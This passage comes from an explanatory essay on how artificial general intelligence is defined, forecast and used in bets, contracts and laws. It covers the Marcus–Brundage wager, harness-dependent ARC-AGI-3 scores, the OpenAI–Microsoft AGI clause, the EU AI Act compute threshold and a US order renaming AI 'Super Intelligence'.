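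- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within a limited amount of play

Ben could forecast this event, since none of the tests depends on whether the system really understands anything. But one system has to pass all four tests. If each has a 90% chance of being passed by some date and the chances are independent, the chance that all four are passed by then is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

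The Turing test has caused the most argument. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, describes the contest's traditional final, in which four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes a round. A program that fooled half the judges would win silver. The post argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because an expert judge who finds one weakness can keep probing it.

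It also suggests that a perfect program would sometimes fail by chance. If a program is so good that each judge can only guess, it has a ½ chance of fooling each one and an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four. A human in the program's place would do no better, so people cannot "reliably" pass this test either.

A program also has to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze prize, pointed out that giving the exact population of Norway would look inhuman, while "no idea" would look human but not intelligent. A judge could also ask for something that the developer has trained the program to refuse.

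The condition on SAT exams causes a different problem. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and past exams are widely available online. A model that has helped to prove famous theorems might therefore fail to count because its training data included eleven old exams, and outsiders could not check whether it did.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the answer to this question as a future date. Even with better models, settling it cleanly would require a new contest like the one that ended in 2019 and a developer willing to search its training data for exam papers.

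Metaculus has a second AGI question with stronger conditions, including robotic skills. In 2020 the median forecast was that AGI was about 50 years away. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, the forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict in one respect, because a system that could do every remote job might fail the robotics requirement. It also considers the definition too lax, because a system could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or original research.

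Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete criteria narrow the target and make it easier to reach, and that forecasts on such platforms are therefore probably too early. The robotics condition shows that concrete criteria can instead make the target harder to reach. People also disagree about how closely forecasters read the criteria, and some forecasters may answer only the question's title.

### Ten tasks, of which eight are enough

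Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, avoided some of these problems in their wager. They listed ten tasks in December 2024 and agreed that success at eight by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
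4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books of Pulitzer calibre.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar calibre.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

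Tasks 7 to 9 must also be done with little or no human involvement. Developers may tailor a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel chosen by both men will judge the result. The terms are based on what would be feasible at modest cost, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so that the result doesn't depend on what companies find profitable.

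Marcus and Brundage describe the first four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, the next two as requiring expertise and the last four as pushing the limits of the most able people. Even if AI does the first six, Brundage needs two of the last four. Task 10 has a fairly exact test, because a later clarification requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. If AI passes that test, he still needs at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9, all of which contain the word "calibre". The outcome may therefore depend on how highly the judges rate a novel or a screenplay, or on whether they count a great result in mathematics as a scientific discovery.

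Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000 for charity, which is a good bet only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000). In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet's 10-to-1 odds mainly show how confident Brundage was.

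Nobody has won yet, because the deadline is more than a year away. *2025 in AI predictions* reports Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The mathematical results of 2026 probably help Brundage most with tasks 9 and 10, but solving chosen problems does not show that a system could convert any 20 papers the judges picked.

### "AGI has arrived"

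OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Even a clairvoyant who knew everything Astra could do would have to ask Huang what he meant before judging his claim.

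The AGI Society therefore compared Astra with the tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test to the ten tasks above. It found that there was evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. The combined abilities of several systems don't show that any one of them is general, and the Society noted that a stronger OpenAI model had found the Navier–Stokes proof, while Astra had put it in a form that a computer could check.

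Researchers who do define AGI disagree about whether it has arrived. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks it arrived with the early large language models. Those models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, and he treats generality as separate from skill. A pocket calculator, for example, has superhuman skill but no generality. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, so today's models don't qualify. Because their definitions differ, the two could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agreed about every test result.

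The consultancy Forrester took a more useful approach in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026). It judged that Astra met the definition of AGI it had published 13 months earlier, and it declined to make that definition stricter. Others don't have to accept the definition just because it was set in advance, and Forrester sells advice on the subject. But Forrester at least applied a definition it had already committed to, and it warned readers in the title not to expect too much.

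### One model, two scores

The most widely repeated evidence for the September claims was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, also reports a score of 62.7% for the same model. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers.

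ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI offers its customers to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories instead of losing them. With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

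OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games with the same two changes. The official harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in a short time.

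The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so it suits comparisons between models. The other harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game does not forget a plan after each move. Neither of Astra's scores is therefore the true one, and a prediction that no model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 would be right or wrong depending on the harness, which the forecaster probably did not specify.

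ARC Prize had predicted that machines would still need more moves than people even after they could solve the games. Astra, in the harness that kept its reasoning, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, whereas the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in response to Astra's result.

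### Freelance projects and staff work

Some researchers measure AI by work that people get paid for. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra, the model that Huang and Brockman had been talking about, scored about 21%.

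In the same month, the research group Epoch AI reported results that seem to contradict this progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Both results can be true because the tasks, the standards and the scoring all differ. A freelance project usually comes with a description of what the client wants. Research staff often have to decide what is worth finding out, and Epoch AI found that the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The index compares a model's work with that of whoever did the original job, which may have been ordinary, like some of the reference translations described earlier. Epoch AI compares the model's work with what a demanding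 employer wants.

Counting only passes can also hide how close the failures are. Measured against the staff standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A model that scores 82% on every task passes none of them if passing requires 100%, but a modest improvement could take it from no passes to many. "None on any task" is therefore a poor guide to how long the limit will last. The count still matters to an employer who can't use a report until someone fixes the remaining 18%.

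A company deciding whether to hire fewer freelancers for well-described projects doesn't need to know whether the model is AGI, and neither does a research institute thinking of replacing its analysts. The index would be more useful to the company, and Epoch AI's test would be more useful to the institute.

### Rules for writing resolution criteria

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. The cases above suggest several rules for writing them:

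1. Describe the achievement and leave out the label, so that Ana and Ben answer the same question.
2. Say whether a system has to exist, be on sale or have changed something measurable, such as employment.
3. Say what counts as the system, including the harness, the budget, the help people may give and whether several models may share the work.
4. Name the people it has to match, and make sure that they could pass the test themselves.
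5. Use facts that outsiders can find out. The contents of private training data are a bad choice.
6. Name the judge, and say what happens if the test closes or changes.
7. If the judge is a panel, report the result as a forecast of what the panel will say.

A question for Ana and Ben that follows these rules might read:

> Before 1 January 2030, will a single AI system that the public can buy complete 80% of the Remote Labor Index projects at least as well as the human professional did, as judged by the index's evaluators? The developer may choose the harness but must describe it. Nobody may help the system during a project, and no project may cost more than the professional's fee. If the evaluators stop publishing results before that date, the question is void.

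Ben can give this a high probability while denying that the system would be AGI. People could still argue about some things, such as how evaluators compare two very different designs for the same logo. But the judge is now the same for everyone, and any dispute will be about particular pieces of work.

### When exact criteria miss the point

These rules don't remove the trade-off between rigour and relevance that Karger and colleagues described. A question about 24 rooms in an old video game is little help in judging whether AI will transform an economy. Exact targets also give developers a reason to improve the score itself once it becomes famous, so it may rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure. The proposed question about freelance work has the same weakness. A developer could train a system on similar projects until it passed, and the system might still be unable to manage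 a month-long job that changes halfway through.

Sarma and colleagues recommend following several imperfect measures because no single one can be definitive. Returning to a vague question would not help, since people would again interpret it differently. A forecaster might instead ask separately about freelance projects, staff research, AI's share of research and development at AI companies, and employment. Differences between the answers would be informative. For example, high scores on freelance projects with no change in employment could mean that companies are slow to adopt AI or that the projects are unlike most jobs.

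Forecasters' accuracy also varies by measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Those tests alone would overstate the forecasters' accuracy because, according to the AI Futures Project, forecasters in the same exercise underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

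Some measures also give quick feedback. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organization METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts could see within weeks that they had probably guessed too low, whereas their forecasts for AGI may take decades to check.

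Forecasts can also cover a wider range of outcomes by pairing an easier task with a harder one in the same area. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does this in five areas, including video games and mathematics. For each area, it names one task that it estimates AI has about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If AI does the easier task but not the harder one, readers can tell roughly how far it has come, which a single threshold cannot show.

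Using several measures helps only if people don't combine them into one number. Sarma and colleagues describe a framework by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others that divides general intelligence into ten areas, such as reasoning and memory, and gives GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. If the ten areas count equally, a system with full marks in nine and no long-term memory would score 90%, yet be useless to an employer who needs an assistant that remembers last week's instructions. Choosing how much each area counts is another way of defining AGI, so people who publish such a total should also publish the ten scores next to it.

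## How definitions affect contracts, laws and official advice

Forecasters can each use their own definition of AGI, but the parties to a contract and the officials who apply a law need a shared one, because someone has to decide who gets paid or which companies must follow a rule. Definitions also affect official advice, where the harm is harder to see because it may be that nobody tried something worthwhile.

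### From a definition to a missed gain

Imagine a pensions office that wants to know whether a program could draft replies to its letters.

1. An adviser says that language models do not really understand what they read.
2. The head of the office takes this to mean that they cannot answer letters about pensions.
3. So the office never tests a model on its letters.
4. Three years later the share of bad drafts has fallen from 30% to 2%, and nobody in the office knows.

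The adviser may have been making Searle's point, which allows that a machine could reply perfectly. The head of the office treated it as a forecast that the machine would make mistakes. A test on a few hundred old letters would have corrected the forecast, but the office didn't run one because of the forecast.

In December 2023 the judiciary of England and Wales advised judges not to use public chatbots for legal analysis, because the current ones did not produce "convincing analysis or reasoning". This was an empirical claim, since a judge can read an analysis and decide whether it is convincing. The warning was also sensible at the time. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 did well on a simulated bar exam, but a New York judge had recently fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Later results were better but mixed. In a trial that Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues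 reported in 2025, law students who used a newer reasoning model worked faster and analysed problems in more depth, but the model also introduced some invented material. Because the guidance refers to "current" chatbots, a judge who reads it in 2026 may apply it to newer systems that its writers had not seen.

Definitions mattered more in an older British case. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's research. He divided the field into advanced automation, the study of the brain with computers, and a "bridge" between the two, mainly robots. He counted useful machines under the first category and discoveries about the brain under the second, so most of the disappointments were left in the bridge. John McCarthy objected that the scheme left out what he considered the main work, the study of problem solving in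 its own right. Lighthill also looked at what programs could do, and judged that the best ones played chess like experienced club amateurs. That was about right in 1973, but five years later Chess 4.7 won a game against David Levy. British funding for AI fell after the report and did not recover until the 1980s.

These cases are weak evidence of harm. The advice to judges may have prevented enough mistakes to outweigh the help they lost by following it. Lighthill and the ALPAC committee were describing programs that really were weak, though many people took the committee's economic judgment about translation as a limit on machines. Funding might have fallen whatever words they had used. A convincing case would need records of officials rejecting a system because it did not "really" reason, even though it could have done their work at the time.

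As a simple precaution, the pensions office can run the same few hundred letters through a new model each year, whatever its adviser thinks about machine understanding.

### The OpenAI and Microsoft agreement

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to be highly autonomous and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Lawmakers saw this definition early, because Jack Clark (2018), who then worked at OpenAI, included the charter in his testimony to a US House subcommittee.

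A definition that requires a system to outperform people at most work concerns what the system does, so in principle someone could observe whether a system meets it. But "most" is ambiguous, because work can be measured by jobs or by wages. If desk work makes up 40% of jobs and 55% of wages, a system that outperforms people at all desk work and nothing else meets the definition by wages but not by jobs.

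*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) mentions a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can measure profit precisely, but it is a poor indicator of general ability. A company could earn that much from several narrow products, and a general system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI would owe Microsoft a share of its revenue only until the panel confirmed AGI, so an earlier confirmation would save OpenAI money at Microsoft's expense. The announcement gave no details of who would sit on the panel or how they would interpret "most economically valuable work".

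Meanwhile, the heads of both companies were playing down the term AGI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came. Defining the goal that late would make it very easy to claim success.

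On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether it had been achieved, had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft published the same terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
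|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended. That follows from the companies' words about the payments, but it is an inference about the rest of the clause, because neither announcement mentioned AGI or the panel.

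A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), notes the odd timing of statements by OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, who both said that AGI had arrived about four months after the companies removed the trigger. Under the old terms, a formal declaration from OpenAI would have sent GPT-6 Astra to the expert panel, which would have had to decide whether a system that matched professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects outperformed people at most valuable work. The president's opinion has no effect on the payments under the new terms.

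Fixed dates also have a drawback, because the terms don't adjust to the technology. Microsoft's share in 2030 will be the same percentage whether AI does most desk work by then or has hardly improved. The companies gave up that flexibility in return for knowing when the terms end.

### Measured and judged triggers

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful systems face the same choice between something they can count and something a person has to judge. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both. Companies that offer a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. Regulators presume that a model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

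Engineers can estimate that number before training starts, with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion pieces of text, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, or about a thirtieth of the threshold.

The rule is clear, but computation is only a rough guide to ability. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a model that would once have needed 10²⁵ operations would need 1/32 as many, about the number used to train GPT-3. The threshold also doesn't account for what developers add after training. The same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with another.

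The Act therefore allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its abilities and number of users. A company above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. These judgments can account for factors that the threshold misses, but companies find them harder to predict, and officials may not make them until a model is widely used.

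A test can be exact and still be impossible for outsiders to check. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework for AI developers. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, three government bodies are to develop a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as "frontier" models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test, but it also prevents outside researchers from examining the test's construct validity. Developers can't work out for themselves how close their models are to the threshold, though they may ask the government whether a model they are working on is likely to cross it.

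OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Under the charter, a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The commitment relies almost entirely on judgment, because somebody would have to forecast AGI and decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, and the charter doesn't name anyone to do either. AGI is less prominent in the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

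| Trigger | What decides it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, in the EU AI Act | Training records | Abilities that come from better methods or a better harness |
| Designation by the European Commission | Officials' judgment | Risks that officials notice late |
| The American frontier-model test | A secret benchmark | Dangerous abilities that the test leaves out |
| The AGI panel of October 2025 | Experts' judgment | Large gains in ability that fall short of AGI |
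| The payment terms of April 2026 | The calendar | Any change in what AI can do |

Ability thresholds, however good, also leave out how much people rely on a system. Huxiu gives the example of a bank or hospital that reorganizes its work around AI, stops training staff in the old methods and can no longer operate without it. The system might never pass any test for AGI, but its failure could do more damage than the failure of a much more capable model that nobody used.

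### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump signed an order, published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that changed the government's name for AI but not what the name refers to. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. Under a passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), they "will not acknowledge" the older terms. They have no deadline for switching and need not change documents they have already issued.

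Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Trump's order instead adopts the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter in a government office now officially counts as "Super Intelligence" because it predicts whether a message is junk.

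The order's stated reason for the new name is that today's most advanced systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used. That might justify renaming those systems, but the new name also covers all other AI systems. The claim that the US government already uses Super Intelligence is therefore true by definition, and would be true even if the government used only software from 2016.

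The definition may not last, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Meanwhile, people are using both "AI" and "super intelligence". Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" still had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or was close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

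Confusing the meanings could make a law too broad. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A bill that used the order's definition would ban spam filters, which he evidently didn't intend. A forecaster who asks whether Congress will restrict superintelligence by 2028 should specify which meaning counts.

### Words that promise too much

The pensions office could also make the opposite mistake. A salesman might tell the head of the office that a model "reasons", so she pictures a careful clerk, and the office starts using the model without testing it on any letters. The office could then send out hundreds of confidently worded replies that give the wrong pension age.

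In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words that make this mistake easy. Polysemy, where a word has several related meanings, is usually harmless. They call it *strategic* when speakers benefit from keeping two meanings available, and they coin the term *glosslighting* for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense while audiences hear the everyday one. If someone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant the technical sense. The speaker need not intend to deceive anyone, because the effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

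LaCroix and colleagues' best example is "reasoning". A well-known paper on *chain-of-thought* prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Later technical reports used "reasoning capabilities" for what LaCroix and colleagues describe as better scores on standard benchmarks. They find the same pattern in "alignment". The word suggests harmony between AI and human values, but developers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers fit people's recorded preferences.

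A company that glosslights makes the novelist's mistake about authors in reverse. It defends a claim about benchmark scores and lets its customers draw a conclusion about judgment, much as the novelist defended a claim about words and drew a conclusion about book sales. Both use an easily defended meaning to protect a conclusion that needs its own evidence.

LaCroix and colleagues also repeat the view that what people call artificial intelligence is neither artificial nor intelligent, and state that AI as companies advertise it "does not exist". An official could easily read that as a claim about what the products can do. Replacing the disputed words with technical ones wouldn't help much either. "The model writes intermediate text before its answer" is more accurate than "the model reasons", but the pensions office can't use it to work out how many letters the model will get wrong.

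Hanna and Bender make a related complaint that "AGI" is a vague term with great influence on policy. They argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate both Stargate, a huge AI infrastructure programme, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. They worry that officials who expect AGI to solve climate change or homelessness will neglect measures that are available now. They advise anyone who hears a promise or threat about AGI to ask what social or political problems the speaker wants to hide.

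Hanna and Bender are right that "AGI" is too vague to support a spending decision, but that vagueness is not evidence about what machines will do. In June 2025 they described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, and wrote that talk of AGI wrongly suggests such programs can do jobs like "doing science autonomously". Within eighteen months AI systems had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, some without human help. Mathematics is only one part of science, and nobody has a program that ends homelessness. Still, while the motives of people who talk about AGI are a good reason to check their claims, the way to check them is to examine the systems' work. An official who had asked only about motives would have been badly prepared for the mathematical results.

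### What sets the pace of change

Even an office that measures everything correctly may gain little from a good model if its rules require a clerk to retype every draft. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think such obstacles will do more than advances in AI's abilities to determine how fast AI changes society. They still expect those abilities to improve quickly, and they call AI transformative. They therefore disagree both with people who think superintelligence will overcome all obstacles and with people who want to fit AI into institutions as they are.

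Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. An optimist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic has identified the right obstacle but stopped too early, because people could then ask how to speed up drug testing.

The claim that obstacles limit AI's effects can be tested only if a forecaster names the obstacle first. Otherwise, if AI improves and medicine doesn't, one can always name some obstacle afterward, and if medicine improves quickly, one can say that the obstacles there were small. A forecaster could predict, for example, that AI will double the number of promising new drugs entering trials by 2032, but that the average time from first trial to approval will fall by less than a tenth unless regulators change the rules. Rapid approvals under the old rules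 would refute that prediction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, contains a bolder version of the claim, that the spread of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind the inventions. Counting how many hospitals let a particular kind of system act without a doctor's approval would test that within a few years.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. They had expert reviewers judge research papers written by AI agents, and the reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which is necessary to test whether the gap is growing, since one round of rejections can only show that a gap exists.

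Anyone betting on the gap between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks should decide how to measure it before seeing the scores. If success rises from 60% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 10% to 25% on open-ended tasks, the difference grows from 50 to 65 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 6 to 3.6. It would be accurate to say either that the gap had widened or that it had narrowed.

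Other parts of their view are not forecasts. "Resilience must become central" is a recommendation, so no benchmark score could refute it. But the claim that resilience is now the most neglected defence against AI risks could be checked by adding up what governments and companies spend on each defence. The claim that AI has "potential for broad societal benefits" is compatible with almost any outcome, because the potential might never be realised.
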